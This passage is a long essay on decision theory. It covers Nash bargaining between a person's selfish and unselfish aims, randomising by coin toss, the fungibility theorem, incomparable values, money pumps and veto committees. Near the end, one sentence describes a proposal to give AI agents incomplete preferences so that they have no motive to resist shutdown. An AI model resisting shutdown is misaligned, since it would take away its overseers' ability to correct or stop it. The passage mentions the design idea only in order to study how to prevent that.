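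In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for bargaining that has this property. The rule starts from a fallback, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree, and picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. Suppose that a person who can't decide wastes the whole budget, so both fallbacks are zero. The product is then

x × r(1 − x) = r·x(1 − x)

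The ratio multiplies every option by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which option is best. The remaining factor, x(1 − x), is highest when *x* is one half, so the selfish side gets half the budget whether *r* is 1.01 or a million.

The ratio doesn't affect the best split because Nash's rule doesn't put the two sides' values on a common scale. The best split is the same whether the person measures the unselfish side's value in lives or in dollars, so they can choose it without deciding how many holidays a stranger's life is worth.

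The even split depends on what each side gets if they fail to agree. If the selfish side would get 40% of the budget anyway, perhaps because the person spends undecided evenings relaxing, the bargain gives it 70%. It also gets 70% if it would get nothing without a deal, but the failure to agree would destroy past good work worth 40% of the budget to the unselfish side. A side that can do a lot of damage therefore gets more, even if it never does any. This is a common objection to using Nash's rule to decide what is fair.

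The two sides may also differ in bargaining power. The usual model gives each side's gain an exponent before multiplying the gains, and the two exponents add up to 1. Each side then gets a share of the budget equal to its exponent. Someone whose unselfish side had an exponent of 0.015 would give away 1.5% of any income, which is close to the steady share Meer and Priday found across American income groups. But they also found that a household's giving rises faster than its income, which fits the model less well.

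Choices in laboratory experiments fit this bargaining model even less well. A player in a dictator game who bargained this way would pass the same share of the tokens whatever each token was worth to the other person. A few of the students in Fisman and colleagues' experiment did so, but most changed the share when the price of giving changed.

### The same choices from one utility function

An observer who sees this person divide budgets can't tell that a bargain took place. If *S* is the selfish side's value and *A* is the unselfish side's, maximising *S* × *A* gives the same answer as maximising ln *S* + ln *A*, just as it did for wealth and height. So an agent with a single utility function that adds a selfish term and an unselfish term, each with diminishing marginal value, would choose exactly as the bargainers do. This holds whenever the outcomes are certain and the fallbacks stay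 the same.

The Watcher contrasts parts of a person with components of a utility function, but the contrast makes no difference for these choices. The even split rules out a utility function that is linear in both values.

Other ways of bargaining can lead to choices that no utility function explains. Under a rule proposed by Kalai and Smorodinsky, each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have had. Suppose a person divides ten free hours between their selfish and unselfish sides, and each hour is worth 1 to whichever side gets it. Either side could have had all ten, so each gets five. Now suppose that the next day the selfish side wants only to swim, and the pool is open for five hours. The most it could have had is five, and the unselfish side could still have had ten, so the selfish side gets 3⅓ hours and the unselfish side gets 6⅔. The person could still have chosen the even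 split, and the only options that disappeared were ones they hadn't chosen the day before. A utility function that ranked the even split highest on the first day would still rank it highest on the second. Under Nash's rule, the person would choose five hours each on both days.

List's dictators also gave less when they could take a dollar from the other player. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule predicts a drop, because the new option raises the most that the selfish side could get. But with zero as the fallback, it predicts that the gift will fall only from $2.50 to about $2.14, much less than List found.

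### One free Saturday

To tell Nash's bargain from a utility function, we need something the two sides can't divide. Suppose a person has one free Saturday and can rest, volunteer, or toss a coin to decide between them. Resting is worth 1 to the selfish side, volunteering is worth 4 to the unselfish side, and neither is worth anything to the other side.

An expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers the coin toss, because its score for the toss is the average of its scores for resting and volunteering, and an average can't be higher than both. The bargainers instead multiply what each side can expect from the toss, which is 0.5 for the selfish side and 2 for the unselfish side.

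| How the person scores an option | Rest | Volunteer | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two values, then average over the toss | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Multiply the two values, then average over the toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average each value over the toss, then multiply (the bargain) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third rows give the same answer whenever the outcome is certain. They differ here because the agent in the second row multiplies the values within each outcome, and in every outcome one of them is zero.

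The idea that a coin toss can keep the peace has long been used in arguments about fairness. The economist Peter Diamond (1967) used it against John Harsanyi, who had argued that society should rank gambles as an expected utility maximiser does. In the kind of case Diamond used, two people have an equal claim to something that only one can have, and tossing a coin seems better than simply giving it to one of them. Diamond accepted Harsanyi's principle for an individual's own choices but rejected it for society's. In the bargaining model, a person is in effect more like Diamond's society.

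Mark Machina (1989) gave the best-known version of the example. A mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. If her daughter wins the toss, her son can point out that she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, so she should toss again. The mother replies that he has had his chance. A person who tosses a coin to decide how to spend Saturday faces the same difficulty if it comes up "volunteer", because the selfish side would do better with another toss. The bargain works only if the person treats the result as final.

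A standard defence of expected utility against such cases came up in the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong post. Giving the last sweet to Alice outright and giving it to her because she won a coin toss are different histories of the world. Someone who values the second more can have a utility function that assigns it higher utility, and then they aren't preferring a gamble to both of its outcomes. But this defence makes the test impossible to fail. The post's author agreed that the test should leave the coin out of what the person cares about. A fair test must therefore find people who want the toss for what it does for each side, not just because they like tossing coins.

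The zero fallback also leads to a result few people would accept. Suppose the person must choose between a definite plan and a lottery with a 1% chance of resting, a 1% chance of volunteering and a 98% chance of wasting the day. The lottery's product is 0.01 × 0.04, which is just above zero, so it ranks above volunteering for certain, which scores zero. If each side already has something from the rest of the week, a sure Saturday for one side no longer scores zero, and it ranks above such a lottery. An even coin toss between resting and volunteering can still rank above both sure options.

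A person who faces the same choice repeatedly doesn't need the coin. They can rest on half of fifty-two Saturdays, or take half a million of each fruit over a million choices, so the test has to use a choice that comes up only once.

### People who choose to toss a coin

People often randomise when experimenters let them. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) reviews the evidence from choices between lotteries that pay the participant. In a 2017 experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, 71% of participants gave different answers when the same question came up several times in a row, and 90% did when the repeats were spread out. In an experiment by Feldman and Rehbeck, 94% of participants showed some preference for a mixture.

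This is weaker evidence against expected utility than it looks, because some people randomise when no bargain could explain it. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that a sizable fraction of people randomise even when one option is better whatever happens. When Rehbeck and Stelnicki let people mix two sums of money, more than 70% of the mixtures gave some chance to the smaller sum, though any part of a person that likes money would prefer the larger one. Those people are either making the same kind of mistake as Rubinstein's card guessers or choosing carelessly.

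Adeney designed an experiment with 900 online participants to find out why people mix. Each participant first chose the odds between two lotteries, and later chose the odds between one of those lotteries and the mixture they had made. If they had made the mixture because they liked it better than either lottery, they should have put all the weight on it. If they leaned towards one lottery but wavered, they should have leaned the same way again, so someone who had put 70% on the first lottery should have put more than half on it when the alternative was their own mixture.

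About half of the answers in the first part put all the weight on one lottery. Of the rest, 75% to 80% were consistent with wavering. Fewer than 15% were consistent with a real preference for the mixture, a smaller share than random answers would have produced. Participants could also skip a question and accept a lottery that Adeney had chosen but not disclosed, as people might if they had no settled preference. They did so for 10% to 15% of the questions in the first part.

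The bargain over Saturday makes the same prediction as a real preference for mixtures. If the person chose even odds and could then choose between resting for certain and tossing the coin, under the bargain they would always toss the coin. Adeney's result is therefore evidence against the bargaining model, but only indirect evidence, because his participants chose between amounts of money for themselves and had no obvious conflict between selfish and unselfish aims.

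Experiments with a second person come closer. Karni, Salmon and Sopher (2008) had people set the odds on who would win a prize that couldn't be divided, and a considerable number gave themselves and the other person an equal chance. In a later experiment, many people randomised between unequal payments, but hardly anyone randomised between $10 each and nothing for both, so carelessness doesn't explain all the mixing. But fairness explains it at least as well as an inner bargain does, because the other person has a claim to a fair chance, as Machina's children do. A better test would offer a choice such as the free Saturday, where nobody else is waiting for the result.

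### Giving up ten for ten and refusing fifty

A person with selfish and unselfish sides can also make choices that leave one side worse off than it could be, with no benefit to the other. Suppose someone refuses to give up 10 units of selfish value for 50 units of unselfish value, then gives up 10 for 10 the same week. If they reversed the two decisions, they would lose the same 10 units of selfish value and gain 40 more units of unselfish value, which is a Pareto improvement among their own values.

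To avoid this kind of waste, the person must apply one exchange rate to every request they could accept at the time. Suppose five requests arrive. Each uses up 10 selfish units, and they yield 100, 50, 20, 10 and 5 unselfish units respectively. The table shows which requests the person accepts at different exchange rates.

| Unselfish units the person requires per selfish unit | Requests accepted | Selfish cost | Unselfish gain |
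|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 150 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 30 | 170 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 50 | 185 |

A person who accepted the last three requests instead of the first three would give up the same 30 units for a gain of 35 instead of 170. But no row in the table is a Pareto improvement on another, because the selfish side loses something with every extra gain. Consistency requires the person to have an exchange rate at the margin, but it doesn't determine what the rate should be or how much they should give. The rate can also rise as they give up more, so someone who requires 2 unselfish units per selfish unit at first may require 8 after a long week of helping.

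The Watcher gives similar advice in *Self-Integrity and the Drowning Child*, saying that the pupils who would jump straight into the pond are wrong to let one part of themselves "hammer down" another. With more thought, they could have found a way to serve the selfish part too, with little loss. Keltham's plan to undress first, for example, saves clothes worth dozens of hours of work, and it doesn't harm the child if the child can safely wait fifteen seconds. But if the delay adds even a small risk of death, the two aims conflict, and the person still needs an exchange rate between them.

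### A weight for every value

The swap of 10 for 50 is a simple case of a more general result. *A fungibility theorem* (Nisan, 2013) states the result and credits it to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong. Nisan wanted a reason to maximise expected utility that would persuade someone who didn't already do so. The best-known theorem on the subject, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, applies to agents whose preferences obey four axioms, and Nisan pointed out that people's preferences don't obey them.

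Suppose that someone cares about several things, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilisation, and can put a number on each. A policy is a plan for the rest of their life that says what they will do in every situation they might meet. Each policy has an expected score on each value. The theorem says that if no other policy is a Pareto improvement on theirs, then for some set of weights, none of them negative, their policy maximises

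c<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + c<sub>3</sub>v<sub>3</sub> + …

where each *v* is the expected score on one value and each *c* is its weight. The ratio between two weights is the exchange rate between those values. The theorem assumes that the person can mix any two policies, which they can do by picking one of them at random today.

A graph shows the idea of the proof when there are two values. Each policy is a point, with its selfish score on the horizontal axis and its unselfish score on the vertical axis. Because the person can mix policies, the points fill a region with no dents in its edge. A policy that allows no Pareto improvement lies on the upper right part of that edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the relative weights of the two values.

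A weighted sum of values might seem to bring back the million apples. But the sum is linear in the values, and each value can still have diminishing returns to time and money. Suppose the selfish side's value is √x and the unselfish side's is √(1 − x). With weights of 2 and 1, the person maximises

2√x + √(1 − x)

and gives 80% of the budget to the selfish side. With equal weights they split it evenly. Every other split also fits some pair of weights, so the theorem doesn't push this person towards either extreme.

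If both values are linear, as in the bargain over *x* and r(1 − x), the edge of the region is a straight line. A mixed choice then requires weights of *r* on the selfish side and 1 on the unselfish side, and those weights make every split equally good. The theorem therefore allows an even split but doesn't single it out.

The theorem also depends on what counts as a value. One commenter imagined someone who needs both food and water and can have either 1,000 units of one or 100 units of each. Any weighted sum of food and water is highest with 1,000 units of one, but the person would then die within about a day instead of surviving for 100 days. Tossing a coin to choose between food and water even raises the expected amount of both, to 500 units each. Someone pointed out in reply that food isn't the kind of value the theorem requires. When only the food supply is at stake, the person doesn't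 want to maximize the expected amount of food, because they don't want to risk having none.

The commenter accepted this but doubted that happiness, whether one's own or everyone's, would meet the requirement either. The same doubt applies to selfish and unselfish values. For example, the person would enjoy success far less while their sister was struggling.

### Weights that move

In Nash's bargain, the weights that fit the even split change with the ratio. The selfish side must have twice the unselfish side's weight when *r* is 2, and ten times when *r* is 10. Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, objected in the discussion of *A fungibility theorem* that a person can always pick an outcome that allows no Pareto improvement and still have no single set of weights that explains all their choices. Wei Dai cited the rules of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky as examples.

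Nisan replied that the person should apply the theorem once, to a policy for their whole life, before they know which options they will meet. Suppose that a full year of unselfish effort next year will do either 1 or 9 units of good, with equal probability. If the two sides wait to find out and then bargain, they split the year evenly in either case. On average, the selfish side gets half a year and the unselfish side gets 2.5 units of good. They could instead agree now to spend the year selfishly if the figure is 1 and unselfishly if it is 9. The selfish side would still get half a year on average, but the unselfish side would get 4.5 units.

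The agreement made in advance is a Pareto improvement on waiting, and the two sides would also reach it by applying Nash's rule before they know the figure. It fits a single set of weights, such as 3 on the selfish side and 1 on the unselfish side. Whichever figure comes up, the person devotes the whole year to one side. Someone who saw only that year would think the person had a linear utility function, even though neither side gave up its claim to a fair deal.

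That does not fully answer Wei Dai, because the terms of the agreement depend on what the person expects. If they think there is a 90% chance that the figure will be 9, then under Nash's rule they spend the whole year selfishly if it is 1 and keep 44% of the year for themselves if it is 9. When they thought the two figures were equally likely, they kept nothing at 9. An expected utility maximiser who finds that the figure is 9 divides the year the same way, however likely they had thought that was.

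Nisan concedes part of this in a note added to the post. The weights that would improve on a person's current policy depend on their beliefs, and it isn't clear whether they should use their current beliefs or their earlier ones. In the example, a person who learns that the figure is 9 faces this problem, as Machina's mother does after the toss. They have promised the whole year to the unselfish side, but a new bargain based on their new beliefs would give the selfish side half.

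Wei Dai also doubted that the theorem would help anyone decide. A person may have to find a policy acceptable to all their values before they can read off the weights, and by then they have already made the decision. Nisan agreed that the theorem doesn't tell people what their weights are. Wei Dai thought that people could probably make local improvements to how they decide now, such as reversing the 10-for-10 and 10-for-50 decisions. But those improvements don't require replacing ordinary judgement with a weighted sum.

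Avoiding waste is also a weak requirement. Another commenter imagined ten values and three outcomes. The first scores 100 on one value and 0 on the other nine. The second scores 99.99 on that value and 50 on each of the others, and the third scores 99.98 and 45. The second is a Pareto improvement on the third, and neither of the others is a Pareto improvement on the first, yet most people would much prefer the third to the first. Someone who gives away everything and someone who gives away nothing may both avoid waste, so the theorem does not by itself protect the selfish side.

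### Who settles the argument

If a person is only a collection of parts, it is hard to say which part should win. One reader of the Watcher's lesson pointed out that the person has no other goals by which to judge between the parts, and each part would like to overrule the rest. Nash's rule needs no judge, but somebody still has to choose the rule, the fallbacks and the bargaining power, and a different choice would change what each part gets.

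*Both or Nothing* (2021), a response to Yudkowsky's piece, argues that people can settle such conflicts only by appealing to further values about how to settle them, which it calls meta-values. Some people would rather suffer than be mediocre, and would willingly become an instrument of some great purpose. For them, letting one part overrule another may truly express who they are. On this view, Yudkowsky has no basis for telling them they are mistaken. His advice suits people who, like him, dislike overruling a part of themselves, and according to the essay these are the vast majority.

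This seems right as a reply to the Watcher's advice, and it also applies to the bargaining model. Nash's mathematics doesn't show that a person's selfish side ought to have a claim to half. Someone who thinks a stranger's life matters more than a holiday will see an even split at a ratio of a million as a failure to act on their values, even if the rule accurately describes what they do.

The essay also agrees with the Watcher that most people don't trade selfish and unselfish aims at a fixed rate. It proposes instead that people are less willing to sacrifice for the common good the worse off they are, and that below some minimum they won't contribute at all. The writer suspects their own utility function is roughly like this. So a reader who accepts the Watcher's description of selfish and unselfish parts can still describe them with a nonlinear utility function. The person with logarithmic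 utility who kept $50,000 before giving anything to strangers fits the essay's description quite well.

*Both or Nothing* gives a practical reason to look after both sides. The writer can manage a small donation without much motivation, but not a career, and can't stay motivated by a life that offers no happiness of its own. Suppose a person cares only about unselfish results, and the good they do per hour is proportional to the share of their time, *x*, that they spend on themselves. Their results are then proportional to

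r·x(1 − x)

which is the product that Nash's rule maximises. They too should split their time evenly at every ratio, although they have only one value and nobody to bargain with. To distinguish this person from the bargainers, we could ask what they would do if they found a way to stay motivated without rest. The bargainers would go on resting, and this person would stop.

Even people who find the language of parts useful may not want to take it literally. In a reply to a reader of *Self-Integrity and the Drowning Child*, a commenter worries that people who think of their parts as people, or even as animals, are on the wrong path to self-integrity. The commenter had tried to keep the story from suggesting such a model, and is apparently Yudkowsky, since they mention having edited the story. If so, the bargaining model is more literal than what he had in mind. But it makes the claim about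 ratios exact, and it doesn't require the parts to be people. It needs only two ways of scoring an option and a rule for combining them.

The essay *Splitting the Self* warns that therapies that ask people to talk to their different parts are helpful for modeling inner conflict but may also create it. If so, researchers who want to run the coin test on selfish and unselfish aims will have to be careful how they describe the choice, because a person who has just heard that one part of them wants to rest and another wants to volunteer may ask for a coin toss they would never have thought of otherwise.

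## Choosing a career when two goods have no exact exchange rate

Someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist may find, after long thought, that neither seems better. Yudkowsky's agent never has this problem, because it values an apple at exactly 1.01 oranges. In Nash's model, where a person is treated as two sides bargaining, each side can also put an exact number on every option. A person without an exact exchange rate between two goods has no weights for calculating the best combination of them.

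The philosopher Joseph Raz used the choice between a legal and a musical career as an example in 1986. Suppose the legal career pays $80,000 a year and the musical one $40,000. If the two were equally good, a legal career that paid $81,000 would be better than the musical one, because it would be better than the legal career at $80,000. But many people who were torn at $80,000 would still be torn at $81,000. If they are right that neither career is better, the two were not equally good at $80,000.

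The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces this reasoning, now called the small-improvement argument, to the 1950s. R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, who later worked with Keeney on the multiplicative utility function.

Yudkowsky's agent trades apples for oranges at an exact rate. It values 1,000 apples and 1,010 oranges equally, so one extra orange decides the choice. A person who can't rank two careers, and still can't after one is slightly improved, has incomplete preferences. This means that for some pairs of options, the person neither prefers one nor considers them equally good.

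### Why the extra salary doesn't settle it

The simplest explanation is that the person has an exact exchange rate but doesn't know it. Perhaps the legal career would be exactly as good as the musical one if it paid $93,400. Music is then better than law at either $80,000 or $81,000. This explanation is plausible for careers, since nobody knows how a career will turn out. People can misjudge even which snack they will want next week.

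The philosopher Ruth Chang replies in *Hard Choices* (2017) with a case where ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a slice of apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and neither tastes better to you. A dollop of whipped cream improves the pie, but the pie still doesn't taste better to you than the sorbet. You are judging only how the desserts taste to you right now, and nobody is better placed to do that. Chang allows for a margin of error, and says you can add a second dollop if the first falls within it. But people can probably compare a pie with a slightly better pie more precisely than they can compare pie with sorbet, so an improvement big enough to notice in the pie could still be too small to settle the choice between the desserts.

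Raz concluded that such options are incomparable: neither is better, they are not equally good, and their values are not related in any other way. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the present debate to a test he proposed. Under this test, two options have no common measure if neither is better than the other and a third option is, or could be, better than one but not the other. The legal career at $81,000 is such a third option.

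Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argued that "better", "worse" and "equally good" leave out a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Her argument can be applied to the two careers by cutting the lawyer's salary $1,000 at a time until law is clearly worse than music, and therefore comparable to it. Chang holds that a small change in a single respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so the careers stay comparable as the salary is restored in the same small steps to $80,000. Since neither career is better at that salary and they are not equal, they would be on a par. But reasoning of this form seems to prove too much. It would also show that a man with a full head of hair is bald, because adding a single hair never turns a bald man into one who isn't.

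John Broome also varies the salary, but he thinks the difficulty comes from vagueness. In his example in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), a secure career is better than an adventurous one if it pays a great deal and worse if it pays very little, with an unclear zone in between. Suppose the zone for law and music runs from $60,000 to $120,000, and neither career is better within it. The upper edge should be blurred, so that at $121,000, say, it is neither true nor false that law is better, though it is plainly false that music is better.

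Broome applies his collapsing principle, which is unrelated to an agent's collapse onto one good. If it is false that music is better than law, and not false that law is better than music, then law is better. So law is better at $121,000, and the same holds for every salary in the supposedly blurred edge. The edge must therefore be perfectly sharp, so that a single dollar decides which side of it a salary falls on. Broome's alternative is that the whole zone is vague. Within it, there is no settled answer to whether law is better or whether music is, as there may be no settled answer to whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

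To support the principle, Broome imagines a committee that must name a suburb of Canberra after the greater of two Australians. Suppose it would be false to call Wye the greater, but not false to call Exe the greater. The committee should then obviously choose Exe, and Broome infers that Exe must be greater. That doesn't quite follow, because Exe could be the safer choice without being the greater person. Several philosophers have also published counterexamples to the principle. *Hard Choices* makes a different objection to the vagueness account. If the answer were merely unsettled, people could settle it however they liked, and the choice wouldn't feel hard.

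The explanations also differ over what the person may reasonably do.

| Explanation | How the two careers compare | What the person may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are tied, but the person can't tell which | The better one, if they can find it |
| Incomparability | Neither is better, and no other relation holds | Either, if a choice only has to be no worse than the alternative |
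| Parity | Comparable, but neither ranked nor tied | Either |
| Vagueness | One of the usual rankings holds, but it is indeterminate which | Possibly indeterminate too |

Philosophers disagree about the condition in the second row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thinks the person is justified in taking either option because there are reasons for both. Chang thinks a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, so whether the careers are on a par or incomparable matters a great deal to her.

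### A range instead of a rate

To see what incomplete preferences do to the million choices, suppose an apple is worth somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1 oranges, and nothing narrows the range further. The agent prefers one basket to another only if it is worth more at every rate in the range. If *w* is the rate, a basket with *a* apples and the rest oranges is worth

1,000,000 + (w − 1)a

Suppose an agent chooses a million pieces of fruit and values each orange at 1. If it values each apple at 1.1, replacing an orange with an apple raises the basket's total value by 0.1. If it values each apple at 0.9, the same swap lowers the total by 0.1. If it values each apple at exactly 1, all baskets are equally good, so the agent may take all apples, all oranges or any mixture.

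The result changes if the range lies entirely above 1. When an apple is worth between 1.005 and 1.02 oranges, swapping an orange for an apple improves the basket at every rate in the range, so the best basket again holds a million apples. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds even if the premium isn't exactly 1%, as long as the same fruit is worth more at every reasonable exchange rate.

A person's own good and other people's good are much less alike than two pieces of fruit. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that duty and self-interest rest on different basic principles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a possible source of incommensurability. Suppose someone values an hour of their own free time at somewhere between 2 and 50 hours of a stranger's, however many hours each has. If an hour of volunteering saves strangers one hour, the person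 should keep all their free time, and if it saves strangers 100 hours, the person should give all of it away. If it saves 10, the person may divide their time as they please.

Incomplete preferences therefore allow people to mix the two goods over a range of ratios, which may be wide. The Watcher says that people keep something for themselves "whatever the ratio". That would follow only if the range had no upper limit and something besides incompleteness led people to mix within it.

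### Trading down, one fair swap at a time

Being free to choose either option can lead to a loss when choices come one after another. Suppose a person with a legal career paying $81,000 is offered a musical career. Neither is better, so they may accept. If they are then offered the legal career at $80,000, they may accept that too, since again neither is better. They would then be back in the same legal career with $1,000 less pay, which they consider worse.

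Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, because the person could now pay to get A+ back and start again. The agent whose range runs from 0.9 to 1.1 can lose fruit the same way. It may trade 1,000 apples for 950 oranges (0.95 oranges per apple), then trade those for 900 apples (about 1.06 oranges per apple). Both rates are within its range, but it has lost 100 apples. Ten rounds at these rates would leave it with about 349 apples. Alice lost three apples in a similar way.

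An agent with complete preferences can't lose this way by swapping between options it considers equally good. If A+ were as good as B, and B as good as A, then A+ would be only as good as A, but A+ is better.

One reply is that the agent can protect itself by never taking an option worse than one it gave up earlier. The person who left A+ for B would then refuse A, and the fruit trader who gave up 1,000 apples would refuse 900. This rule doesn't determine the first choice between law and music, so the agent's preferences stay incomplete.

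The drawback is that the agent's choices depend on its history. Suppose two clarinettists have the same tastes, skills and prospects, but one of them once turned down the legal job at $81,000. Both are now offered a legal job at $80,000. The rule stops only the one who refused the earlier job from taking this one, though it would be identical for both. This seems to base a decision about the future on past losses. But Machina's mother also relies on history when she tells her son that he has had his chance, and most people find her answer reasonable.

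Broome responds, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that someone who chooses music over the better-paid legal job has in effect also chosen music over the worse-paid one. They can still change their mind, but then they repudiate the earlier choice. That may leave them worse off than they could have been, which Broome doesn't consider irrational in itself. It would be puzzling only if they endorsed both decisions at the same time.

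Other replies apply only to careers, since the fruit example requires no commitment. A person who keeps switching isn't really pursuing either career, and success in one may require commitment to it. Chang suggests that by committing to one of two options on a par, people create a new reason to stick with it.

### A committee with vetoes

An agent can also avoid the pump by keeping what it has unless a trade is a definite improvement. In 2019 John Wentworth, a researcher who writes about the theory of agents, proposed thinking of such an agent as a committee in which every member has a veto. His example is someone who won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but would swap either for a pizza with both. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, and a trade goes ahead if neither loses by it.

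The fruit trader's committee also needs only two members, one who values an apple at 0.9 oranges and one who values it at 1.1. Both must consent to any swap, so the committee won't sell 100 apples for fewer than 110 oranges, because the second member would object, or give more than 90 oranges for 100 apples, because the first would. This rules out the swaps that lost the trader 100 apples, since one member would object to each of them.

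Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Markets were one of his main examples. Each trader may have a utility function, but the market as a whole generally has none, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which changes as they trade. He suggested that human behaviour might also look roughly like a committee's.

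The committee model predicts that people stick with what they already have, whereas Nash's bargaining solution picks a division of the budget from scratch. An agent facing the million choices starts with an empty basket, and both committee members would prefer either fruit to nothing, so their vetoes don't determine which fruit it takes. Even if we can describe someone as a committee, that doesn't show that they contain separate parts, because a person with no view on how two pizzas compare would refuse the same trades.

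Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee would last. *Why Not Subagents?* describes two members, John and David, who both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about anchovy. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can do better by signing a contract in advance to drop both vetoes. Let pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy be worth 2, 1 and 0 to John, and 1, 0 and 2 to David. Suppose they are equally likely to hold mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to hold anchovy and be offered pepperoni.

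| | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both drop their vetoes | 1 | 1.5 |

After signing, the committee trades mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, as an agent with a single utility function might. If this argument is right, incomplete preferences tend to become complete.

The contract seems able to benefit even a single agent with no members, though this isn't obvious, because neither of the two swaps is an improvement from the agent's point of view. The contract replaces an even chance of mushroom or anchovy with an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni, and the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom. The philosopher Caspar Hare discusses a choice with the same structure, in which one gamble gives a better set of chances than another although, whichever way the coin lands, its outcome isn't better than the other's. He thinks people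 should take the gamble with the better chances, which seems right.

The contract depends on knowing the odds. If the offer of anchovy is nine times as likely as the offer of pepperoni, John loses by signing unless the contract allows fewer than two in nine of the swaps he dislikes. An agent that can't foresee its offers has no basis for setting the terms, but it can still remember what it has given up and refuse anything worse. Whether coherence requires complete preferences therefore depends on what counts as coherence. An agent can avoid a sure loss without ranking everything, but if it must also get every gain it could foresee, it will often have to act as if it had a complete ranking.

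*The shutdown problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes training artificial agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they are useful but have no motive to resist shutdown. The plan would fail if such agents had good reason to complete their preferences.

### Is there a common currency?

Whether people have exact exchange rates between goods is partly a question for psychology. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) argues that people have no general scale on which they value everything, and that they compare options only with respect to the particular value that matters at the time, which it calls a covering value.

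Walasek and Brown give the example of a university choosing between two job candidates. One has a score of 62 on a citation index and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has 40 and 7. The university should hire the first if only research matters, and the second if only teaching matters. If both matter, they hold that no exchange rate exists between a 22-point lead on the citation index and a 3-point lead in teaching. The selectors have to decide by one value or count how many values each candidate wins on.

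Counting wins can go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a renter knows only how three flats rank on three features, where 1 is best:

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Flat 1 beats flat 2 on location and size, flat 2 beats flat 3 on location and rent, and flat 3 beats flat 1 on rent and size. A renter who paid £10 each time to move to a flat that was better on two of the three criteria could go from flat 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1, ending up £30 poorer. This is worse than having incomplete preferences, because the renter actively wants every swap, and no committee with vetoes can represent a cycle. Walasek and Brown accept that such inconsistencies are possible, but cite a review by Arkes and colleagues that found little evidence that inconsistencies harm people's wealth, health or happiness. They think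 one value is usually clearly relevant in everyday life, so the conflict seldom arises.

Some of the evidence against a common currency of value comes from people's trouble with unusual trade-offs. Vlaev and colleagues found that what people pay to avoid pain depends strongly on how much money they have available. Someone with a fixed exchange rate between money and pain wouldn't behave this way. But a person with diminishing marginal value for money would also pay more when richer, so the finding counts against a common currency only if the sums were too small to change what a pound was worth to them. Kahneman and colleagues found that people's judgements of punitive damages were erratic unless the researchers gave them a scale. That could mean people had no exact value in mind, or that they had one and didn't know how to express it in dollars.

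Deparis and colleagues tested incomplete preferences more directly. They asked people to choose between flats that differed in rent and distance from the city centre, and let some of them answer "cannot compare" as well as "indifferent". Those people answered "cannot compare" almost 20% of the time, mostly where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. Experiments without this option may therefore record a missing preference as a tie. However, people might give this answer either because they have no exchange rate, as in Raz's explanation, or because they are unsure what it is. *Hard Choices* cites experiments by Messerli and Reuter as evidence that people make the judgements in the small-improvement argument, but those judgements are ambiguous in the same way.

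The psychologist Jonathan Baron has argued that trade-offs are difficult in practice but not in principle. He imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise her risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, even though her own life and her pregnancy are very different goods. Walasek and Brown reply that she could be following a simple rule instead of weighing one good against the other.

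A rule that ignored amounts would give the same answer if the risk were 50%, but many women would then hesitate. This suggests that amounts matter, even between very different goods. But easy cases don't require an exact exchange rate. If the highest risk a woman would accept is somewhere between 5% and 40%, the treatment in Baron's example is clearly worth having, while a risk of 20% leaves her with a hard choice. Her case and the lawyer's both fit a range of exchange rates better than an exact rate or none.

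Brain scans may not settle whether people value different goods on a common scale. Activity in some regions rises with the value of different rewards, including money, food and attractive faces, and Smith and colleagues found that activity in one region tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for faces. But Walasek and Brown argue that such correlations can appear without a common scale. Piantadosi and Hayden showed that a person who chose by whichever feature varied most between the options would often behave much like a utility maximiser. Padoa-Schioppa objected that this rule can't work for goods of different kinds, because there is no way to compare how much their features vary. This is a good objection, but it also raises the question of how the brain compares such goods at all.

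Evolution doesn't guarantee a common scale either, even though natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Walasek and Brown suggest that it could have given people separate tastes for high-calorie drinks and symmetrical faces without any way to trade one against the other. They allow exceptions where both sides of a choice can be measured in the same natural unit, such as the energy in a food and the energy needed to reach it.

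Money may be another exception. Most students in the giving experiments chose between their own money and a stranger's almost as if they had a single utility function, and both payoffs were in dollars. Someone choosing between a legal career and relief work has no common unit for comparing the two, so their exchange rate between selfish and unselfish aims may be much less exact.
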